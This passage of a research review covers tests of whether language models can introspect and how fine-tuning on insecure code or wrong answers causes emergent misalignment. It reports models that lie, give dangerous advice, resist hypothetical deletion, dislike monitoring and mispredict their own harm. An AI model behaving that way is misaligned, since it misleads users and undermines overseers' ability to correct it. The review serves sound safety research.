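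Refusals cannot explain the whole gap in pass rates. The chat model refused on about 23% of injected trials. If it had passed all of those, its pass rate would have been about 39%, still about 20 points below the code model's. The rest of the gap could come from milder denials that the judge did not mark as refusals, from a real difference in ability, or from the scoring.

The scoring was lenient. In *Building an LLM Judge*, ostegm explains that to pass, a response had to state explicitly that the model noticed something and loosely match the injected concept in meaning. One response passed for "ocean" because it mentioned a "large area" and a feeling that was "very very big". The judge was GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, which ostegm tested on 105 labeled responses that had not been used to develop the judge. It accepted 88.3% of the true passes and rejected 96.4% of the true failures.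 All 105 responses came from the 3B chat model, so the test did not measure the judge's accuracy on the 32B code model.

Detection also varied by concept. The code model's net detection was +90.6% for silence, so if each concept had the same number of trials, the other three averaged about 48%. Silence was also the easiest concept for the chat models. A vector for silence pushes a model towards phrases such as "a sense of quiet", which sound like natural answers to a question about its own processing. Some trials may therefore have passed only because the vector changed the model's wording.

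### Five correct names in 216 trials

bamdad's first run found nothing. No model named an injected concept in any of its 216 trials, not even the code model. bamdad then measured how much the injection changed the next-token probabilities and found hardly more change than from a random vector (a KL divergence of 0.012 versus 0.009). The injection strength came from a study of steering, which had aimed for coherent text, and it was roughly 4 to 18 times weaker than Lindsey's. bamdad repeated the tests at a single higher strength, chosen to match Lindsey's before seeing any new results.

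Each model again had 216 trials, with twelve trials for each of six concepts on each of three random seeds. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent and named the right concept. The code model succeeded five times (2.3%) and the 32B chat model never did. Neither model succeeded when nothing was injected or when the injection was a random vector of the same size.

bamdad gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 2.8% for the code model. These limits equal 1/72 and 2/72, and each seed had 72 trials, so the interval is probably just the range of results across the three seeds. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for rates near zero, runs from 1.0% to 5.3%. For 0 of 216, which was the chat model's result and also the code model's result in each control condition, it runs from 0 to 1.7%. The code model's interval therefore overlaps with the chat model's and with those of its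 own controls, although bamdad describes it as separate from the controls.

Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce such an uneven split. If five successes fall at random among the 432 trials, the probability that all five belong to the code model is

$$\frac{\binom{216}{5}}{\binom{432}{5}} \approx 0.031$$

Adding the equally unlikely case in which all five belong to the chat model gives a two-sided $p$ of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

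Even this overstates the evidence, because the test assumes independent trials, but each concept appeared 36 times per model and some concepts are much easier than others. Counting concepts instead of trials is more cautious. In the best case for the code model, the five successes came from five different concepts, and a sign test gives $p = 2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$. If all five came from one concept, they are no evidence of a difference on other concepts. bamdad lists noise among the possible explanations and calls the result an observation, not yet a claim.

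The chat model affirmed an injected thought in 47.2% of injected trials, or about 102 of the 216, and never without an injection, but it named the wrong concept. From this, bamdad concludes that the two models differ in naming the injected concept, not in noticing it. But the post does not give the code model's affirmation rate, so it is unknown whether the two models noticed injections equally often. The post also gives no affirmation rate for the chat model under a random vector, which would show whether its affirmations depended on the concept.

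### The same chat models, different results

The two studies also disagree about the smaller chat models, where code training plays no part.

| Model | Net detection (ostegm) | Correct naming (bamdad) | Affirmation (bamdad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat 0.5B | −34.8% | 0% | 13.0% |
| Chat 1.5B | −12.8% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Chat 3B | +28.4% | 0% | 17.6% |
| Chat 7B | +31.3% | 0% | 30.6% |
| Chat 14B | +41.1% | 0% | 2.3% |
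| Chat 32B | −48.8% | 0% | 47.2% |
| Code 32B | +58.5% | 2.3% | not reported |

The conflict is clearest for the 14B chat model. It had the highest net detection of any chat model in ostegm's study and almost no refusals, yet in bamdad's study it affirmed an injected thought in only 2.3% of trials and never named one. The method changed this model's score by about 41 points, more than the 38.5-point gap between the code and chat models in ostegm's comparison without refusals.

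Several differences in method could matter. bamdad used one layer and one strength and required the right concept, while ostegm tried several layers and strengths and accepted a loose match. The timing of the injection can also have a large effect. In a small early test of the 3B chat model, ostegm found a pass rate of about 50% when the injection covered the whole prompt and about 14% when it covered only the answer.

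The wording of the question is another possible explanation. ostegm asked whether the model noticed anything unusual about its processing. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. A question like this can therefore get many positive answers that are weak evidence of introspection.

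### Did the code model have fewer trained denials?

ostegm suspects that post-training taught the 32B chat model to deny having experiences and that the code model lacks this habit. There is a precedent among the Claude models. Lindsey tested variants whose post-training aimed to minimise refusals, and some of them did better than the released versions of the same models. Others often reported injected thoughts that were not there.

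Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested the effect of denials by changing the models. They removed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests from the activations of Gemma3-27B, a Google model. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, detection with correct naming from 4.6% to 24.1%, and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Removing the refusal direction also helped in four other models, including Qwen2.5-14B, and removing a random direction mostly did not.

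A second experiment used DPO to train models on about 1,000 pairs of answers in which the better answer affirmed having internal states and the worse one denied it. This increased detection of injected concepts most in Gemma3-27B and Qwen2.5-14B and left false positives near zero. Pairs that taught an emotional tone greatly increased false positives, and pairs that taught cautious wording had no effect. The content of the denials therefore seems to matter more than the style of the answers.

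This is good evidence that training a model to deny injections can hide its ability to detect them, including in a smaller relative of the 32B chat model. It does not show that the code model lacked such training. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the code model denied injections by default, and that an injection raised its probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. ostegm found no refusals from the code model, which shows only that it accepted the question, not that it would answer "yes".

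*Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier post by that project's lead researcher, vgel, gives the example of injecting "cat" into the code model. The model wrote that there had been no injected thought, although the injection had raised its probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52%. With an added explanation of how a transformer could access its earlier states, the same injection raised the probability from 0.76% to 53.1% (the average over nine concepts was 39.9%).

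Later experiments in *Latent Introspection* suggest that the explanation's content is only part of the reason. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of question wording and background text, scoring each by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of injections detected and the share of injection-free trials correctly denied. Guessing would score 50%. The original wording scored 50.1% alone and about 70% with the explanation. A vaguer question, about whether some concept seemed especially salient, scored 68% alone and 84%, its best score, with meaningless filler text. The vaguer question may avoid triggering a denial, but the injected concept could also make "yes" the natural answer even if the model isn't monitoring its internal states.

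The researchers injected concepts in layers 21 to 42 of 64. Signs of detection inside the code model appeared around layer 48, peaked around layers 58 to 62 and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The drop could come from post-training, pretraining or the unfamiliarity of the question, and the experiments do not distinguish these causes.

### Does code training improve detection?

Post-training can give a model the ability to detect injected concepts, as well as suppress its reports of them. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. Neither the base model nor the SFT version could distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The DPO version could, with almost no false positives. The SFT version gained the same ability after a short round of DPO with a low-rank adapter, but further SFT on the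 preferred answers did not help. DPO therefore appears to work because it contrasts better answers with worse ones.

They then varied the subject of the preference data. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing the effect of code and math. The first results column shows the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points.

| Preference data | Detection minus false positives | Detection with correct naming |
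|---|---|---|
| All subjects | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| All except code | +14.2 | 6.8% |
| Code only | +8.3 | 3.4% |
| All except math | +12.7 | 6.0% |
| Math only | +7.8 | 1.6% |
| Multilingual only | +14.9 | 6.0% |

Removing the code examples made almost no difference. Models trained on code alone or math alone still had some ability to detect injections, but they did worse than the model trained on the full mixture, especially at naming the injected concept. These results are evidence against the idea that code especially helps introspection, at least in preference training. They are weaker evidence about Qwen2.5-Coder, whose code training was continued pretraining on a far larger scale.

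### Are the code model's representations easier to name?

bamdad's leading guess is that code training produces cleaner internal representations. An injected concept would then be easier to turn into a word, which would explain why the chat model affirmed injections but named the wrong thing.

However, general models also commonly say "yes" and then name the wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 3.6% to 53.9% of injections but named only 1.3% to 13.9% correctly. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. A chat model that shows the same pattern therefore does not need a special explanation.

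In another experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the injected concept far less often, especially with injections in the middle and later layers. Continued injection during the answer seems to push the concept's word into the text. In the Qwen2.5 comparison, bamdad injected concepts while the models were answering, so a model that responds more strongly to the vector would name more concepts even without better access to its internal state. ostegm found that the code model did best at an injection strength of 3, while the chat model needed 4 to 5, which is consistent with the code model responding more strongly. Neither study measured how much equally strong injections changed each model's output.

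*Latent Introspection* avoids this problem by removing the injection before asking the question. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report that they could not reproduce free naming of concepts in the code model under these conditions, so they gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. They measured the mutual information between its choices and the injected concepts, which would be zero if the two were unrelated and 3.17 bits if the model always chose correctly. The code model reached 1.66 bits with the best prompt and 1.05 with the accurate explanation.

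The code model's success was uneven across concepts. With the accurate explanation, it chose "programming" 99.7% of the time when programming was the injected concept, but it also chose "programming" 43% of the time on average across all nine concepts. It almost never identified cats or bread. Its strong leaning towards programming, which is unsurprising in a code model, inflates its score for that concept.

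The same paper includes a chat model for comparison, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had no code specialisation.

| Measure | Code 32B | Chat 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy, no explanation | 50.1% | 55% |
| Detection accuracy, with explanation | 69.6% | 88.6% |
| Best concept identification | 1.66 bits | 1.19 bits |

The chat model was better at detecting injections, so code training is not necessary for detection. The code model was better at identifying them, which fits bamdad's guess. But the chat model is more than twice as large, and the researchers tested it with a different injection strength and fewer seeds. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, another general model, differed from both. The explanation lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because it then reported an injection on 97% of the trials without one. Because general models differ this much, the code model's higher identification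 score is weak evidence about the effect of code training.

Macar and colleagues also measured how well a model names injected concepts by starting its answer with the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", which removes its chance to refuse or deny. The same test could help explain the gap between the 32B chat model and the code model. If the chat model then named concepts as well as the code model, reluctance would explain much of the gap. If it still did worse, the explanation would have to lie in its representations or in how strongly it responds to the vector.

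### Bias towards "yes"

An injection can also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found an extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how far each of 40 combinations of layer and strength shifted the model towards "yes", both on a question about injected thoughts and on factual questions with the answer "no", such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The two shifts were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.999, so the "yes" answers about injected thoughts were not evidence of introspection.

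Net detection does not correct for this bias, because it subtracts only false positives on trials without an injection. Requiring the model to name the concept correctly helps, but not if the injection also pushes the concept's word into the answer. A model could then pass with a biased "yes" and a steered word. *Introspection or entropy* proposes this explanation for open models in general. It tested 14 of them by asking about a particular concept and then injecting either that concept or an unrelated one. The shift towards "yes" did not differ significantly between the two injections in any model.

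The bias can depend on the prompt as well as the model. Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias in Qwen3-235B, but at many layers it was as likely to say "yes" when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a layer where it said "yes" more often about itself, injections made it report feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials and agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made either of these claims, which is some evidence of detection.

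Hahami and colleagues avoid the bias by injecting a concept into one of several sentences and asking the model which one it was, so a general push towards "yes" cannot help. At the best layer and strength, Llama-3.1-8B picked the right sentence out of five about 88% of the time (chance is 20%). With ten sentences, its average across all settings was only 16.8% (chance is 10%). *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that a model could classify injections into four levels of strength with up to 70% accuracy. So a small model's "yes" can be worthless as evidence even though the model has some usable information about the injection. Neither comparison of the Qwen2.5 models used this kind of test.

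For the code model, there is better evidence that "yes" reflects more than a general bias. In vgel's "cat" example with the explanation, the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 150. On unrelated factual questions, the average probability of "yes" rose from 0.001% to 0.005%, only about a fivefold increase in odds. Odds are the fairer comparison because even a large increase in odds barely changes a probability that starts near zero. The later controls were less clear-cut. In *Latent Introspection*, the probability of "yes" shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points on factual questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest shift on the introspection question was 39.1 points, but under several prompts the shift was larger on the confusing factual questions.

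Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence that the code model detects injected concepts to some extent, but they did not run their test on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so their results cannot show whether code training improved detection. The two studies that compare the models directly did not control for a bias towards "yes" well enough to show this either.

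## What fine-tuned models say about themselves

Concept injection tests whether a model can report a momentary state, but developers often want to know about lasting tendencies, such as whether a model writes insecure code or gives in under pressure. Fine-tuning can change the behaviour, the model's description of it, and the accuracy of that description. Suppose a model writes insecure code in 5% of its answers and estimates the rate at 5%. If fine-tuning raises the true rate to 80% and the estimate stays at 5%, the estimate becomes wrong. It would also become wrong if fine-tuning raised the estimate to 50% without changing the code the model writes.

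### Describing a behaviour learned from examples

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as making high-risk decisions or writing insecure code, but never described it. The models could still describe the behaviour afterwards, with no examples in the prompt. For instance, one model fine-tuned to write insecure code generated the statement, "The code I write is insecure."

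*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) suggests that a model fine-tuned on unsafe code may not need self-knowledge to say accurately that it produces dangerous code. Pretraining text may already associate unsafe code with such statements, so training on the code could make them more likely.

A stricter test is whether a model's self-description changes back when its behaviour does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this on the full, mini and nano versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned each model on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Both datasets can cause emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers or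 secure code.

At each stage they measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts, generating ten responses to each and counting only the most harmful one. They also had the models choose between harmless and harmful courses of action, and rate themselves as harmless or harmful in four formats, which included choosing between two words and giving a number. The scores in the table run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) and are averages over the three sizes.

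| Measure | Original | After wrong trivia | After correct trivia | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmful choices | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rating | near 0 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings rose and fell with the behaviour. In the trivia models, however, corrective training undid most of the rise in self-rated harm but less than half of the rise in harmful responses. Harmful responses fell from 0.80 to 0.18 in the full model but, judging from the averages, only from about 0.67 to about 0.55 in mini and nano together. A developer who relied on the small models' self-ratings would have thought them much safer than they were.

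Vaugrante and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.79 between harmfulness and self-rating across 15 model versions, and conclude that models can recognise their own harmfulness. But the trivia models may call themselves harmful simply because they have learned to answer questions wrongly, including "are you harmless or harmful?" They rated themselves most harmful when choosing between two options, where the wrong answer is easiest to give, and least harmful when giving a number. Asking them neutral questions about themselves, such as whether they are language models, would help test this.

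The insecure-code models avoid this problem, but they often produced irrelevant output, such as coding instructions. The researchers scored ambiguous answers as 0.5 in two of the four formats. That rule alone could raise the average self-rating to 0.25 at most, so it cannot explain all of the 0.36, but random answers in the other two formats would also average about 0.5. The researchers also had no control model trained only on secure code, so it is unclear how much ordinary code training changes a model's self-rating.

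### Training on statements about the self

Developers can also change a model's self-description directly, by training it on text about itself. In *The Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to claim that they are conscious. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), the models then expressed sadness about shutdown, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a wish for lasting memory and autonomy. The training text did not explicitly include any of these views, and the models stayed cooperative on practical tasks. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the three models also differ in developer and earlier training.

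Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, varied what the word "I" refers to. They used low-rank adapters to train five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five self-concepts, which identified the model with its weights, the running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues explained what counts as the same self and when that self ends, and a second model checked that they contained no preferences, intentions or value judgments.

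The researchers then presented scenarios with a choice of responses. In one, a maintainer proposes to end one attribute of the model, for example by deleting its weights, and keep everything else the same.

| What "I" refers to | Change in refusals to end it (points) | Calls an identical copy itself | Approves copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | not applicable | under 1% | 15% |
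| Weights | +45 | 70% | 53% |
| Running process | +52 | 0% | 24% |
| Model family | +27 | 39% | 42% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 43% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 45% |

The five versions act as controls for one another because they had the same kind of training on different content. Each version's refusals rose for the attribute it identified with and, in 14 of 20 comparisons, fell for the other attributes. A general reluctance to change therefore cannot explain the result.

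The results in the "identical copy" column are less surprising given that the definition for the weights version already stated that anything with the same weights is the same self. The model mostly had to apply what it had learned. The refusals go beyond what the dialogues taught, because the dialogues never described ending as bad, though pretraining text often does. All the results come from hypothetical choices and one training run per version, so they do not show that a model would act to protect itself.

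A model's self-description can also depend only loosely on the facts. A small set of dialogues led copies of one model to give incompatible accounts of what they were.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Ishikawa and colleagues trained five models of 0.6B to 8B parameters on 90 questions such as "Do you fear death?", rewarding answers that the original model judged human-like. They also trained a version of each model with the reward reversed, and repeated every run with five random seeds. The human-like versions resisted misleading user opinions better than the reversed versions but did worse on a test of truthfulness. Because this compares the two trained versions with each other, training in either direction could have produced the differences.

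Code and math data, including the Qwen team's instruction sets, contain little text in which a model describes itself. Training on such data is therefore more likely to change self-reports indirectly, by changing the behaviour the model describes or by weakening or omitting the chat training that teaches a model how to talk about itself.

### Descriptions of AI models in general

A model's self-description can also be roughly right without being about that particular model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 model versions behaved in nine evaluations and asked each to predict its own behaviour. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each school or professional subject. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates across such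 conditions, so a model that gives the same prediction for every condition scores zero.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
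| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking models about themselves gave no better predictions than asking about AI agents in general, but it made the answers more flattering. When a high rate was harmful, models given a description predicted a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves, although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small improvement.

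In some evaluations, the models behaved so similarly that there were few differences between them for self-reports to predict. For example, only about 4% of the reliable variation in which subjects a model did poorly on was specific to that model. But in tests of whether a model follows an airline's rules when a customer presses it to break them, most of the variation was model-specific, and self-reports still predicted almost none of it.

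These results are compatible with those of Vaugrante and colleagues. A model's self-rating may reflect a large shift towards harmful behaviour but not which subjects or situations trigger it. Ordinary code or math training probably causes smaller and more uneven changes than training on wrong answers, and self-reports seem least informative about small, uneven changes.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The training improved some narrow predictions but changed the behaviour too. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions of its tendency to agree correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so they partly reflected how the model behaved before training. For Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation was higher with the new behaviour (0.93) than with the old (0.74).

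Self-reports can even become more accurate because the model's behaviour changes to match them more closely. In a test of demographic bias, training raised the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour by 0.218. But predictions of Llama's behaviour based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.126. Llama's behaviour had become more typical, which accounts for more than half of the gain.

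### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model knows things about itself that an outside observer doesn't. The test asks a model about the answer it would give to a hypothetical prompt. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say that the second character of its answer is "u", without first writing the answer or any reasoning.

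The test has three steps. First, the researchers record a model's answers to many prompts and fine-tune it to predict properties of those answers. They then fine-tune a different model on the same kind of records about the first model, using the same number of examples. Finally, both models predict the first model's answers on tasks that were not in the training data. The self-advantage is

$$\text{accuracy of self-prediction} - \text{accuracy of the other model's prediction}$$

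If both models rely only on the records, the first should have no consistent advantage.

| Model to predict | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model | Self-advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% | 12.8 |

The advantage appears in both directions, so greater general ability cannot explain it. More data also did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama improved little after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%.

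In a second experiment, which bears more directly on fine-tuning, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o version that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. Its predictions had therefore partly adjusted to its new behaviour.

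However, the ability was narrow. The trained models could not predict the length of a response or the main character of a story any better than always guessing the most common answer would. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted its own with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Blandfort and Pawar later found the same limit. Similar training raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single prompts from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation for its self-reports across evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

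The main objection is that a model may predict itself well simply because no other model is as similar to it. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, without fine-tuning. They measured which of two sentences or words a model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which one was better. In simplified form, they fitted

$$r_{AB} = a + b \cdot \text{similarity}_{AB} + c \cdot \text{same}_{AB}$$

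where $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between model A's answers and model B's probabilities, and $\text{same}_{AB}$ is 1 when A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Privileged self-knowledge would make $c$ positive. The researchers found that similar models predicted each other better, but there was no extra advantage for a model predicting itself. Even within one model, the correlation on grammar never exceeded 0.25, which leaves little room for a self-advantage to appear. The models also lacked the training that Binder and colleagues had found necessary.

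*Would this change your answer?* (2026) did include such training. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and the other model's. Neither model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. Both models are small, and the weakest model in Binder and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5, had a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8 points.

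*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, reports that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. This was true even when the other model was stronger. But the other models all came from different families, so an explanation from a more similar model might have helped just as much.

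The dispute is partly about what counts as introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves, because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but does not consider this awareness of their own processing. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) say introspection must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked four models whether their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, and they judged their own temperature no better than another model's. Temperature is an unusually hard case, though, because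 it acts on the network's output after the final layer.

None of these studies compares code, math and chat versions of one model. The grammar experiments by Song and colleagues include Qwen2.5 at four sizes, but only the general base and instruction-tuned versions. Researchers could run Binder and colleagues' test on the 32B chat and code models by training both on records of the chat model's behaviour, and fresh copies of both on records of the code model's behaviour. They could then compare how much better each model predicts its own behaviour than the other model does. The similarity objection would be weaker than in a comparison of Llama with GPT-4o, because the two Qwen models share a base model.

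## Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The team named this effect emergent misalignment. They also tested open-weight models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the code model from the opening puzzle, and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

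In the training data, users ask for ordinary code, and the assistant adds a flaw that nobody requested, without a warning. None of the data is about harming people. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a script should accept alerts only from a company's own web addresses. The assistant's code checks each address against the pattern `https://[\w-]+.mycompany.com`. A bare dot in such a pattern matches any character, so "evil-mycompany.com", which an attacker could register, also passes.

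In the best-known result, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight open-ended questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked those eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better estimate of how far the misbehaviour spreads.

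The effect is real in at least some models. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, misalignment rose on all six of their tests, including by 23.1 percentage points on deception and 13.4 on a set of 240 unfinished sentences. One of these sentences begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". In the open model DeepSeek-V3.1's completions, the narrator ended the friendship after the model was trained on secure code, but threatened the person with a gun and then fired after it was trained on insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure code also made GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two very large Qwen models less aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently in only two of their 12 open models, and they link this to model size and length of training.

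### What the controls isolate

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with two controls.

| Training data | What the user asks for | Code in the answer | Misaligned on unrelated questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | ordinary code | vulnerable | yes |
| Secure | ordinary code | secure | no |
| Educational | vulnerable code, for teaching | vulnerable | no |

The secure-code model learned to write Python without becoming misaligned, so training on code is not enough to cause misalignment. The educational model did not become misaligned either, although it learned to write vulnerable code for users who had a legitimate reason to want it, so vulnerable code alone is also not enough. It seems to matter that the assistant gives a flawed answer to someone who trusts it.

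Both controls have weaknesses. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report that the secure-code data shares less than 5% of its prompts with the insecure-code data, so the two models were trained on different prompts as well as different answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI avoided this problem by having GPT-4o write both correct and insecure answers to the original prompts. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set, and only the insecure answers caused misalignment.

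In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational control dataset and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational. An innocent reason for the flawed code, which first appeared to prevent the misbehaviour, now seems only to confine it to certain contexts.

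### How much flawed code it takes

Ordinary code contains some vulnerabilities, but few developers would train on insecure code alone. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed secure and insecure answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment was still mild when 75% of the answers were insecure, whereas 25% was enough to cause more than mild misalignment when the bad answers were subtly wrong health advice. These results suggest that a code dataset with occasional security holes is unlikely to make a model broadly malicious.

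Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of the original insecure code and harmless chat data, then asked it the eight standard questions. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25.0% when they added an instruction to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string, which made the questions look like the training data. With the same instruction, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Testing a code model only with ordinary chat questions could therefore miss this misalignment.

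The same problem affects attempts to repair misaligned models. Wang and colleagues removed almost all the misalignment from a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%. But when Dubiński and colleagues followed insecure code with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, the models could still misbehave on prompts with code-related cues. Vaugrante and colleagues' insecure-code models also recovered only partly after training on secure code.

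### Wrong answers in math and other subjects

If flawed answers are the cause, flawed answers in other subjects should cause misalignment too. Wang and colleagues tested health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. For each subject, GPT-4o generated 6,000 questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on the correct answers caused no misalignment, while training on the wrong answers caused it in every subject, including math, and caused more of it than insecure code did. For instance, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery and counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly.

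Insecure code may have scored lower on misalignment than flawed advice partly because models trained on it often answer unrelated questions with code, which the grader did not count as misaligned. The team also produced the code data differently from the advice data, which may have affected the scores. The comparison therefore does not establish that flawed code is safer than flawed advice, but it provides no evidence that code is especially dangerous.

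Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a different method to study wrong math in *Persona Vectors*. They found the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" by comparing the activations when the model was instructed to show the trait with those when it was instructed to do the opposite. They then measured how fine-tuning moved the model along these directions. Training on wrong solutions to math problems shifted traits such as hallucination and sycophancy, although the solutions contained no invented facts about the world and no flattery.

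A simpler explanation, as with the models trained on wrong trivia, is that the model learned to give wrong answers in general. It would then make more false statements, and perhaps agree more often with mistaken users, without any change in what it favours. Distinguishing this from misalignment requires testing several different behaviours.

### Eight behaviours and matched controls

Domingues and colleagues built such a set of tests, EMERGE, with 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 flawed datasets, including the original insecure code and Chen and colleagues' wrong math solutions. They also trained a benign control for every run, with matching prompts for 12 of the 13 datasets.

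To keep the training task itself out of the results, the researchers dropped any test prompt on the same subject as the training data. A request for malware, for example, does not count for a model trained on insecure code. They then calculated how much of the possible deterioration had occurred:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the share of answers that show the misbehaviour. If $r$ rises from 20% to 40%, the shift is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. A negative shift means the model improved.

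| Behaviour | Average shift, flawed answers | Average shift, benign control |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Hostility to humans or their oversight | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 |
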